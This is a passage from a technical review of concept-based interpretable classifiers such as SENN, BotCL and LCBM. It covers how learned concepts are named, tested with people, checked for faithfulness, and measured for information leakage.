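Taking concepts from more than one layer may also help. UCBM uses only the last layer before the classifier, and Schrodi and colleagues expect earlier layers to add simpler concepts such as wheels and windows. DDxBasis improved when it used every layer of a frozen network, which suggests that some concepts that seem to be missing from a pretrained network are missing only from its last layer. If concepts are still missing, a compromise is to keep the named concepts and train a small number of new ones on the task, as CBM-AUC does.

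## Finding out what a learned concept means

Concepts learned from annotations come with names, but the concepts of a SENN, a BotCL or an LCBM are only numbers until someone works out what they stand for. A careful user can combine the available methods as follows:

1. Look at the images that activate the concept most, and write down every name that fits them.
2. Look at random images with middling and low activations, and cross out the names that fail there.
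3. If the model has attention maps, check where it finds the concept.
4. If the model has a decoder, change the activation and see how the decoded image changes.
5. Use a network such as CLIP to compare the concept with a long list of possible names.
6. Test the surviving name on images that played no part in choosing it.

Any of the first five steps can suggest a wrong name, which is why the last one is needed.

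### Top-activating examples

De Santis and colleagues show each LCBM concept through the seven training images that activate it most. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, the top images for one concept show animals on light backgrounds, so "animal" and "light background" fit equally well. The explanation for a photograph of a truck favours "light background", because the same concept is active there and a heat map places it on the white sky. Someone who had named the concept "animal" would have thought that the model had detected an animal in the truck photograph.

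Top images can also make a concept look narrower than it is. For one of LCBM's ten concepts in MNIST Addition, the top seven images all contain two 9s, which fits "there is a 9", "both digits are 9" and "the sum is 18". Only the first name would fit an image of a 9 next to a 3, but the top seven include no such image.

About 19% of random pairs contain at least one 9, and only 1% contain two. If the concept were on only for two 9s, it would detect about 5% of the images with a 9, and its F1 score as a detector of 9s would be about 0.10. The other nine concepts also have doubled digits in their top images, but the average F1 for all ten is 0.81, so "there is a 9" is probably the right kind of name.

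### Middling and low activations

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks* argues that showing only the images with the highest activations is arbitrary, because those with the lowest activations could suggest a different name for the same concept. In a SENN, where activations can be negative, the lowest-activation images matter just as much as the highest for reading a prediction.

Inputs that activate a concept moderately show whether its name fits beyond the clearest examples. In an LCBM trained on CIFAR-100, a concept named "truck" was also active for a photograph of a turtle. De Santis and colleagues treat this as a mistake by the model, and the concept did lower the score for "turtle". But "truck" is the wrong name if the concept is often active for images without trucks.

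To check whether a name suits a learned concept, the user can draw a random sample of images in which the concept is active and count how many fit the name. *Tell me why* (2025) describes a self-explaining classifier built on a pretrained image network, and applies this check to 50 images for each prototype (the classifier's counterpart of a concept). On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted one category, and for 17 prototypes all the images did. For a prototype that seemed to mean "human", the figure was 82%, so that name would be wrong for almost one image in five.

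A sample of 50 can still miss a rare second meaning. If that meaning accounts for 2% of a concept's activations, the sample has a 36% chance of containing no example of it. The count also leaves out images that contain humans but don't activate the concept. To estimate how common these are, the user needs to check a second sample, drawn from images in which the concept is inactive.

### Attention maps

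An attention map shows where a model finds a concept but not which property of that area matters. If the map covers the head of a yellow-headed blackbird, the concept could stand for heads, for yellow or for the border between yellow and black. When this concept was turned off, BotCL's image search returned more black-headed birds, which suggests that the colour matters.

A concept can stand for something missing from an image. When Wang and colleagues trained BotCL on MNIST, one concept seemed to attend to a gap where another stroke would have completed a circle. Nobody could tell from the attention map alone whether the concept responded to the gap or to the strokes around it. This version of BotCL has a decoder, so they switched the concept off for a 7 and decoded the result. The decoded image had a circle in its upper part and looked more like a 9, so they interpreted the concept as the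 absence of a circle.

### Changing a concept and decoding the result

BotCL's concepts are nearly binary, so switching one off covers most of its range. For a concept that varies continuously, a row of images decoded from different values of the concept, like DiSENN's, shows more. But with an ordinary autoencoder like SENN's, the row may include values that the decoder never received in training. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* plots the concept activations of 4,000 test images and finds apparent gaps in SENN's activations. A bad image decoded from such a gap is weak evidence about the concept. VaeSENN's activations form a more continuous cloud, as expected from its β-VAEs, so its rows are easier to trust.

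The starting image also affects what a concept appears to mean. To show what VaeSENN's "styles" mean, the students started with a 4 and varied one style at a time from −2 to 2. Two styles seem to rotate the digit, and another moves its horizontal line up or down. A 0 has no horizontal line, so that style must do something else to it, and finding out what would require repeating the test with other digits.

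The decoder also can't show features it hasn't learned to draw, so if a concept responds to both the slant of a digit and a faint detail, the row may show only the slant.

### Naming concepts with CLIP

Norrenbrock and colleagues automated the naming of Q-SENN's concepts. They turned each candidate name into a sentence, such as "This is a photo of a red wing of a bird", and used CLIP to compute its similarity to every training image. For each concept j, image i then gets the weight

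vᵢⱼ = (Fᵢⱼ − meanⱼ) / stdⱼ

where Fᵢⱼ is the concept's activation in that image, and meanⱼ and stdⱼ are the average and standard deviation of its activations. The score of a name is the sum of its similarities, each multiplied by the image's weight. A name scores well if it fits images where the concept is strong and doesn't fit images where it is weak.

Here is a made-up example with four photographs:

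| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| Weight | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0 | 1.63 | |
| Similarity to "red wing" | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Similarity to "black beak" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

"Black beak" is the best match for photo 4, but it fits the other photographs almost as well, so the method chooses "red wing". Taking the other photographs into account is an advantage over naming a concept from its top images.

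Norrenbrock and colleagues checked the names CLIP chose against the human annotations of CUB-200. For each concept, they ranked the annotated attributes by how much the concept's activation rises when the attribute is present. CLIP's choice ranked 43rd on average, while a random choice would rank about 157th. Among attributes of the same type, such as wing colours, CLIP's choice had an average rank of 2.7, compared with 7.3 for a random choice. So CLIP usually finds a related name, but often not the best one on the list.

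The winning name's score helps show when to trust the name. In a test that sorted the concepts into four bands by this score, CLIP's typical choice in the top three bands was the best attribute of its type. A low score may mean no name on the list fits. The method still returns one, so a user who sees only the name would not notice.

### Rebuilding SENN from its description

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks* describes a 2020 reimplementation of SENN by four students, who wrote it because the public code was not an official release and seemed to contain a major bug. Its accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS was similar to the original's, except that the stability penalty reduced accuracy more. The explanations were more disappointing, because the few examples that made sense were not typical. In one example, a concept that seems to combine a horizontal dash with a diagonal stroke counts towards "9",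 and the students admit that such readings take some imagination.

The students did this work as a course project and judged the explanations themselves, without a panel of participants or a count of how many explanations made sense. They also had some reason to look for flaws, since they went on to propose their own improvement, DiSENN. They warn that calling the original results invalid would be too harsh, because many implementation details can affect the outcome. Still, the original evidence for readable concepts also consisted of examples that the researchers chose and interpreted. A SENN can reach the published accuracy without producing readable concepts, as the rebuilt model did, so matching the accuracy does not confirm the explanations.

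### Comparing concepts with known shapes

With a synthetic dataset, learned concepts can be checked against known answers. Wang and colleagues checked BotCL's concepts on 2,000 test images from their dataset of synthetic shapes, where only five of the 15 shapes matter for the labels. They counted a concept as covering a shape if the shape overlapped the area where the concept's attention was above 0.9. They then paired each of the five shapes with a concept to maximize total coverage.

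Completeness measures how well the paired concepts cover their shapes, purity measures whether a concept covers only one shape, and distinctiveness measures how much the concepts differ in what they cover. Two of the comparison methods, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), extract concepts from the network's features without regard to the task. The third, ACE, explains an already trained network and makes no predictions itself.

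| Method | Concepts | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | 5 | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.281 | 0.835 |
| k-means | 5 | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.215 | 0.652 |
| BotCL | 15 | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 0.998 |
| k-means | 15 | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 | 0.747 |
| PCA | 15 | 0.432 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.645 |
| ACE | 15 | 0.614 | 0.221 | 0.151 | – |

With 15 concepts, BotCL classifies almost perfectly, but its concepts are less pure than those of k-means. One covers a single shape, while several others cover more than one. The classifier can evidently work with mixed concepts, but if a user names one after its main shape, the name will sometimes be wrong. The k-means concepts would be easier to name, but a model that uses them gets a quarter of its answers wrong.

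Part of BotCL's improvement from 5 to 15 concepts may come from the pairing procedure, which can choose the best five of the 15 and ignore the other ten. A user would still see those ten in the explanations. The comparison excludes SENN because its concepts cover the whole image and have no location to check.

### Comparing concepts with human labels

Photographs have no built-in shapes to check learned concepts against, but some datasets have human labels. De Santis and colleagues paired each learned concept with one label and measured how well the concept predicted it. The table gives average F1 scores. Label-free CBM takes its concepts from a list of words, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

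| Dataset | BotCL, contrastive | SENN | Label-free CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Even/Odd | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| MNIST Addition | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Skin Lesions | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| CUB-200 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The most striking result is on MNIST Even/Odd, where the task labels only separate odd digits from even ones, yet LCBM's concepts largely correspond to the ten individual digits. SENN comes second on both MNIST tasks, although De Santis and colleagues say that Label-free CBM always does. They say LCBM leads Label-free CBM by up to 0.36, and LCBM's lead over SENN on Even/Odd is 0.27.

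These scores are inflated for every model because De Santis and colleagues matched concepts to labels with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total score. Suppose two learned concepts have nothing to do with beaks or wings. By luck, concept A scores 0.40 for "beak" and 0.30 for "wing", and concept B scores 0.25 and 0.40. The algorithm pairs A with "beak" and B with "wing", for an average of 0.40, although the other pairing would give 0.275. With 112 concepts and 112 labels, the algorithm has far more lucky matches to choose from. A fairer test would choose the pairing on one half of the images and compute the scores on the other half.

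Common labels also raise F1. A concept that is always on scores 0.18 for a digit present in 10% of images, but 0.46 for a bird attribute present in 30% of photographs. The comparison has no row for random concepts, so it is hard to tell how much of LCBM's 0.55 on the birds reflects real agreement. The differences between models are more informative than the scores, since all the models benefit from the pairing. Even then, F1 requires binary values, which LCBM outputs directly, while SENN's activations first need a cut-off.

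LCBM's lead is much larger on a second measure, the concept alignment score, where it gets 0.63 on the birds and SENN gets 0.13. For LCBM, the score is based on the concepts' vectors instead of their on/off values, so much of that lead may come from details that users never see.

### SENN's concepts and the strokes of digits

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, looked for four familiar features in a SENN trained on MNIST with five concepts: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. For each test image, they measured how much closer the network's internal representation was to those of examples with a feature, such as a loop, than to those of examples without it. They then correlated this measure with the relevance of each SENN concept.

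| | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Concept 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Concept 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| Concept 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Concept 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar match concept 2 with vertical lines, concept 3 with horizontal lines and concept 5 with loops. Concepts 1 and 4 match none of the four features well. These results are more encouraging than the students' experience, but the evidence is indirect.

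The correlations use relevance scores, not activations, so they show when the model gives weight to a concept. This can differ from when the concept is present, as with the curled base in the worked example of the handwritten 7.

The other problem is that Crabbé and van der Schaar assigned the known features by digit, without looking at individual drawings. Every 1, 4 and 7 counts as having a vertical line, and every other digit counts as having curvature. This explains why concept 2's correlations with those two features are almost exact opposites. A relevance score that separated 1s, 4s and 7s from the other digits would produce the same pattern, even if it had nothing to do with vertical lines. Labels for individual images, such as whether a particular 7 has a bar across its stem, would make a better test.

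### Do people agree on a concept's name?

Wang and colleagues recruited 20 people for each MNIST concept and 30 for each bird concept. Participants saw test images with the concept's attention map and chose the phrases that best described it from a fixed list, or "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent. For comparison, other sets of images had areas marked by the researchers or covered in random scribbles.

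The next table shows three results. "Found a pattern" is the share of answers other than "None of them". "Same phrase" is the share of pairs of participants who gave exactly the same answer. "Overlap" measures how similar the answers for different concepts were, so lower is better.

| | Marked by researchers | BotCL | Random scribbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: found a pattern | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.122 |
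| MNIST: same phrase | 0.838 | 0.581 | 0.163 |
| MNIST: overlap | 0.071 | 0.199 | 0.438 |
| Birds: found a pattern | 0.949 | 0.874 | 0.212 |
| Birds: same phrase | 0.595 | 0.530 | 0.198 |
| Birds: overlap | 0.512 | 0.549 | 0.574 |

On the birds, people agreed about BotCL's concepts nearly as often as about areas a person had marked. The overlap figures for the birds are much less useful, because even the researchers' markings score only slightly better than scribbles. The fixed list also makes agreement easier. If it offers "head" but not "yellow head", the answers can't show which of the two the concept responds to.

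De Santis and colleagues asked 72 people 18 questions each, half about LCBM and half about BotCL. There were three tasks:

- **Intruder:** find the one image out of five that doesn't belong to the concept.
- **Completion:** look at four images of a concept and choose another that belongs with them.
- **Naming:** describe a set of images in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

LCBM did better on all three. Depending on the dataset, it led by up to 25 percentage points for finding the intruder and up to 64 for completing the set. The names people gave were also more similar to one another, by up to 0.35 on a scale based on word meanings. These are the largest differences, so they aren't a good guide to the difference on a typical dataset. The study didn't test SENN's concepts, and most participants were in their twenties.

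The study took all its images from the concepts' top-activating examples, so it leaves out moderately activating ones, where names tend to fail. People can also find the intruder without agreeing on the concept. In one of the study's examples, the intruder is the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat. Someone who thinks the concept is "not a bird" and someone who thinks it is "not black" would both choose the right picture but expect different things from the model afterwards.

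Recognising a concept in an unfamiliar image is harder. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DisParQ* with a model that assigns every small patch of an image to exactly one learned concept, using a frozen network and no labels. They showed 120 people examples of a concept and asked which of four regions in a new image matched it. People chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 60% for PIP-Net, 53% for CFM (whose concepts come from a network trained on images and text) and 25% by chance. This is good evidence that people can learn what the concepts mean, but almost a third of the answers were wrong, and the task didn't involve the model's predictions.

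### Can people predict what the model will do?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes. People can agree on a concept's name and still predict wrongly. If they all call a concept "head" but it responds only to yellow heads, they will wrongly expect it to be active for a black-headed bird. To predict the model's answers, they also need to know how much the concept counts for each class.

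*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies with 50 people each. Two kinds came from prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the second of which checks an image for a series of prototypes. Participants classified birds without seeing the species names, so they could not rely on prior knowledge.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations hardly helped people notice errors.

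In another task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, against 25% by chance. People answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple tree correctly, so confusion about how decision trees work does not explain ProtoTree's result.

The model was right about all the images in the second task, so the correct class was also the model's choice. But Kim and colleagues directly asked people what the model had predicted for only two methods, both of which use heat maps. One of these, BagNet, always chooses the class whose map shows the most evidence, so people only had to pick the strongest map. They did so for 50.4% of the birds that BagNet classified correctly and 30.0% of those it got wrong, which suggests that an explanation may be hard to read even when it contains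 the answer. The study did not directly test whether people can predict the mistakes of ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

The participants nevertheless liked having explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after seeing their scores. Asking people whether they find an explanation helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

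Prototypes may mislead people because the model measures similarity differently from how they judge it. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced ProtoPNet, reports that the patches closest to a prototype generally share one meaning, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. But when Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked, the ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. The closest patches may well look alike while ordinary matches don't, the usual weakness of top-activating examples. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed the same mismatch in ProtoPNet using specially crafted noise and JPEG compression artifacts.

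The tests may explain some of the poor results. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for requiring fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ widely. It also notes that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, so participants don't follow the model's steps. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. A ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes for each class, with heat maps, scores and weights, so showing all of it might not have helped.

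None of these studies measured whether the explanations of a SENN, BotCL or LCBM help people to predict the model's output. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a study design that would suit these models. It tests how well people predict the decisions of an AI agent driving a simulated racing car, in situations like those it trained on and in unfamiliar ones. One group of 25 people sees prototypes and another 25 see no explanation. For an image classifier, both groups would guess the model's answers for new images, which should include many that the model gets wrong. Otherwise people could do well by recognising what is in the image themselves, without learning anything about the model.

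## Testing whether the explanation matches the computation

People can agree on the name of every concept and still misunderstand a model if its relevance scores don't match what drives its predictions. Researchers can partly test this match, called faithfulness, without knowing what the concepts mean.

### The removal test

To test a SENN, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove each concept in turn by setting its relevance to zero, and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. They then correlate these drops with the relevance scores. A correlation near 1 means that the concepts with the highest relevance matter most to the prediction.

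The handwritten 7 in the worked example started with a probability of 0.87. The test gives these results:

| Concept removed | Relevance for "7" | Contribution to "7" | New probability of "7" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Curled base | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| Line across the top | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The falls have a correlation of 0.90 with the relevance scores and 0.99 with the contributions.

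Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran this test on several tabular datasets, with raw features as concepts. They compared SENN with LIME and SHAP, which scores each feature by its average effect when added to different combinations of the others. They claim that SENN did better on their measures, but show the correlations only in a chart. They also tested a SENN with learned concepts on MNIST.

SENN is nearly guaranteed a good result because its class score is a sum. Setting θᵢ(x) to zero lowers the score by exactly θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), even in an untrained SENN with random values. In the table, the correlations fall short of 1 only because relevance differs from contribution and because the probability of "7" also depends on the score for "2". LIME and SHAP have no such guarantee because they estimate the behaviour of a separate model. That model usually has no coefficient to set to zero, so the tester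 has to alter the input, for example by painting pixels black.

In SENN, removing a concept is a clean, well-defined operation, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that this makes the test more reliable. But it also means that a high correlation is no evidence that training succeeded. The test is more useful for a model like Sarkar and colleagues', where the concepts don't produce the prediction and removing one might change nothing.

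The test also doesn't examine the encoder or the relevance network, so it can't show how they computed the activation of 0.9 and the relevance of 2.0.

### An ordinary network with an additive explanation

Suppose that every concept has an activation of 1 for every image. The model is then

f(x) = θ₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)

If every concept has the value 1 for every image, the relevance network does all the classifying, and it is as opaque as any other network. The model still outputs a list of contributions, such as 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3, that add up exactly to the class score. It does even better on the removal test than a normal SENN, because each concept's relevance equals its contribution. But a reader can't learn anything about a particular image from the list, because the concept values never change.

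SENN's formal condition rules this model out, but the stability penalty is a weaker safeguard. When the concepts are constant, the encoder's Jacobian is zero, and the penalty becomes the size of the score's gradient. Training measures this gradient only at the training images, so the penalty is zero if the scores are flat around each image and change only in the gaps between classes, even though the model classifies entirely through θ.

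The decoder doesn't prevent the problem either. It can't rebuild different images from constant concepts, but it needs only small differences. Take

hᵢ(x) = 1 + 0.01uᵢ(x)

where uᵢ(x) lies between −1 and 1 and describes the image. The decoder can subtract 1 and multiply by 100 to recover uᵢ(x). In the class score, the same differences change each contribution by at most 1%. The concepts would then describe the image well and have almost no part in classifying it.

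A builder can check for this by comparing two images, x and x′, and splitting the difference between their scores:

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ θᵢ(x)(hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)) + Σ (θᵢ(x) − θᵢ(x′))hᵢ(x′)

The first sum is the part due to the activations, and the second is the part due to the relevance scores. Suppose that erasing the diagonal stroke from the 7 lowers its activation from 0.9 to 0 and changes the relevance scores from (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) to (1.5, −1.2, 0.4). The score for "7" falls from 2.00 to 0.12. The activations account for 1.80 of this fall, which is nearly all of it, and the relevance scores account for 0.08. If the concepts were constant, the activations would account for none of it. The split depends somewhat on which image comes first, so it is best to average over both orders and many pairs of images from different classes.

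### Limiting what the weights depend on

Another way to keep the weights from doing the classifying is to restrict the information they can use. Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024), in *CoxSE*, apply SENN to survival analysis, which estimates how soon an event such as a patient's death will occur. Their concepts are raw measurements. In the main model, CoxSE, each weight depends on all the measurements. In a variant called CoxSENAM, it depends only on its own:

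f(x) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ)xᵢ

This restriction is strict, because xᵢ is a single number and wᵢ can't contain any information beyond it. The restriction reduces accuracy when features interact. On synthetic data where the risk included the term 3x₀x₁, CoxSE put 77.9% of pairs of subjects in the right order and CoxSENAM 70.9%. On records of 458,117 cancer patients, the figures were much closer, at 84.4% and 83.9%.

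LCBM applies this restriction more loosely, because each weight depends on a whole vector. If every concept were always on, the class score would be a sum of network outputs, as in the constant-concept case. LCBM's prior prevents this by keeping each concept off for most images, but a vector can still encode the class whenever its concept is on.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this in a related design, the concept embedding model (CEM), which attaches vectors to labelled concepts. The vectors clustered by class. Models whose vectors carried more information about the class were more accurate, but their accuracy didn't depend on how well they predicted the concepts. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which CEMs stayed about as accurate on the bird photographs after losing up to 90% of the concept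 labels. It didn't test LCBM, but LCBM places no obvious extra limit on what a vector contains while its concept is on.

When the weights are the same for every image, the classification must depend on the concept activations, because with constant activations as well, every image would get the same score.

### Leakage in a graded activation

An activation can carry more information than its apparent meaning suggests. Suppose a concept means "this is a 4", and the network gives a handwritten 9 an activation of 0.08 and a 0 an activation of 0.01. A user would read both values as "not a 4" and ignore the difference. But a classifier that separates odd digits from even ones can use it, because a digit that looks slightly like a 4 is more likely to be a 9 than a 0.

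Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept activations can carry information that the concept labels don't. They removed every 4 and 5 from a subset of MNIST and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both labels were "no" for every image. They then froze that network and trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept activations. True concept labels would have given 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, but the activations gave 69%.

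The activation for "is a 4" can leak information about other properties of an image because it depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits. This distance also partly indicates where the image lies among all the others. The activation had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept network had never received the odd/even labels, so leakage can occur even when training doesn't reward it.

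Rounding activations to 0 or 1 only partly solves the problem. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts. For each concept, they cut the space of images in two at random and labelled each image by the side it was on. The table gives accuracy in per cent for telling odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | On/off values | Graded activations |
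|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A hundred random on/off values reach 78% accuracy, so good accuracy with on/off concepts doesn't prove that the concepts mean anything. The Hannover models use constant weights but graded activations, so both kinds of leakage can occur in them.

### Measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a learned concept ĉᵢ with its true label cᵢ. Their concepts-task leakage score is

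CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

I is mutual information, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y. The score is positive if the activation carries more information about the class than the true label does. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, the true labels carry no information because they never vary, so any information the activations carry about odd and even counts as leakage. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much information the learned concepts carry about one another with how much the true labels carry about one another.

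Equally accurate models can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, emphasising the concept labels more in one than in the other. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, one model was still as accurate as a classifier trained on true values, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than that classifier. Its final layer had come to depend on details of the activations that the true values lacked. Across eight datasets, the CTL score's correlation with this kind of loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

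Leakage was also higher in 7 of 9 comparisons when the final layer was linear but the true relationship was not. This is a concern for models with constant weights, because if a weighted sum can't express how the concepts combine, training tends to distort the concepts until it can.

Other measures from 2025 use the same kind of comparison. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds up the gaps between how well learned and true concepts predict the class, starting with the concepts that should be least useful. Its example is a concept for "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that its leakage estimates were less stable with some classifiers than with others, so a single estimate may be unreliable.

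All of these measures require true concept labels, which SENN, BotCL and LCBM don't use. A builder could label a few hundred images by what a concept appears to mean and calculate the CTL score on those. An easier check is to train one classifier on the graded activations and another on the same activations rounded to 0 or 1. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that a large gap in accuracy between the two classifiers indicates unsuitable concepts.

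A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average CTL scores of 0.052 for a concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM's score is so low because the model predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Side channels

A side channel is any route by which information about the input reaches the prediction without passing through the concepts. SENN's relevance network is one. Some designs add a side channel on purpose because their labelled concepts leave out something the task needs. Sinha and Zhang list this among the remedies for leakage. The side channel is meant to carry the missing information so that the concepts don't have to.

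Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding a spare unlabelled activation only partly keeps information about an unlabelled concept out of the labelled activations. They made a dataset in which the class depended on three independent concepts, and labelled only two. The two labelled activations should have carried no information about the third concept, but it could be predicted from them with an AUROC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the spare activation lowered this to about 0.69, and the spare activation didn't reliably learn the third concept.

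*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete. One model in the paper had 22 labelled bird concepts and 500 unlabelled activations. An extra training term rewarded it for predicting the species correctly when the true values replaced the 22 predicted concepts. It classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and predicted the concepts about equally well. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five largest weights belonged to the same concepts as in the restricted model. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

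Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the larger model uses concepts in much the same way and that a partial explanation is still useful. But a large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, and five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Most of the extra 26 points of accuracy presumably comes from the unlabelled activations. Adding up their contributions, as with CBM-AUC, would show how much comes from them. The argument is also stronger for labelled concepts than for SENN's, because users can correct a concept they understand, and the extra training term requires true values.

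Builders can limit a side channel instead of removing it. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) introduces a score for how little the predictions depend on the side channel, and a training penalty based on that score. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses dropout, which switches off parts of the side channel at random during training. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the model no longer relied enough on its concepts once about 40% of them were missing. A similar method might work for a SENN. In some training steps, the builder could replace the relevance scores with their averages over the dataset, which would force the model to classify from its activations.

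### What happens when LCBM's concepts change at random

To test whether LCBM uses its concepts, De Santis and colleagues randomly flipped concepts between on and off. They turned a concept off by setting its value to 0, and turned one on by setting its value to 1 and replacing its vector with the concept's prototype. They measured how accuracy changed as they made flips more likely.

Accuracy fell sharply on five of the seven datasets. When every concept was swapped, LCBM had one of the largest losses of all the models compared, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. This is useful evidence because many models with labelled concepts and attached vectors hardly respond to such changes without special training. The swaps had little effect on Skin Lesions. On MNIST Even/Odd, they left the model no better than guessing between the two classes, although De Santis and colleagues describe this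 response as weak too because accuracy fell only to 50%.

The experiment shows that the predictions depend on the concepts, but not that the concepts mean what they seem to. Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts would also pass, because scrambling them would make a classifier that uses them fail. Random swaps also create combinations that never occur in real images, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

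The test also doesn't separate the effect of a concept's on/off value from that of its vector. Turning a concept off also removes its 128 numbers from the class score, and turning one on replaces them. A more specific test would keep all the on/off values fixed and swap a concept's vectors between two images that share it. If the model's prediction for a photograph of a truck then changed to "car", the vector would be carrying information about the class, since the list of active concepts had stayed the same.

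### Recovering known effects

Researchers know the true effects in simulated data, so they can check the relevance scores against them. Marcinkevičs and Vogt did this with GVAR, their SENN for time series, which uses raw past values as its concepts. They tested whether its relevance scores correctly identify the links between variables and the direction of each effect.

"Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks" scores each pair of variables in a trained GVAR by taking the median size of the relevance over time and keeping the largest value across delays. It then trains a second GVAR on the same series running backwards, where each effect should point the other way. A pair counts as linked if its score is above a threshold, which is chosen so that the two models agree as closely as possible.

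One test simulates several species of predators and prey. Predators reduce the number of prey, and prey increase the number of predators. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true effects that a method finds and the share of absent effects that it leaves out. Guessing gives 0.5. The cMLP and eSRU are neural forecasters whose input weights indicate the effects.

| Method | Any effect | Positive effects | Negative effects |
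|---|---|---|---|
| Linear forecaster | 0.635 | 0.845 | 0.781 |
| cMLP | 0.834 | 0.889 | 0.846 |
| eSRU | 0.755 | 0.501 | 0.650 |
| GVAR | 0.961 | 0.932 | 0.999 |

GVAR is best in every column, and its advantage on negative effects suggests that the signs of its relevance scores are meaningful. It did less well on simulated brain scans, scoring 0.652 for finding links, while the best method scored 0.728. On a simulated weather-like system with strongly nonlinear behaviour, GVAR and eSRU both scored about 0.89, much higher than the linear forecaster's 0.585. In these last two tests, Marcinkevičs and Vogt used the true links to tune each method's settings. Someone with real data couldn't do that and might get worse results.

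Alabdallah and colleagues also used data with known effects. In their simplest dataset, the risk is 0.44x₀ + 0.66x₁ + 0.88x₂, so x₂ matters most. All five models ordered about 67.7% of the pairs correctly, but one of them, CoxNAM, ranked the features in the wrong order. CoxNAM adds up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each feature. These contributions sum exactly to its output, so it would still pass a removal test based on them.

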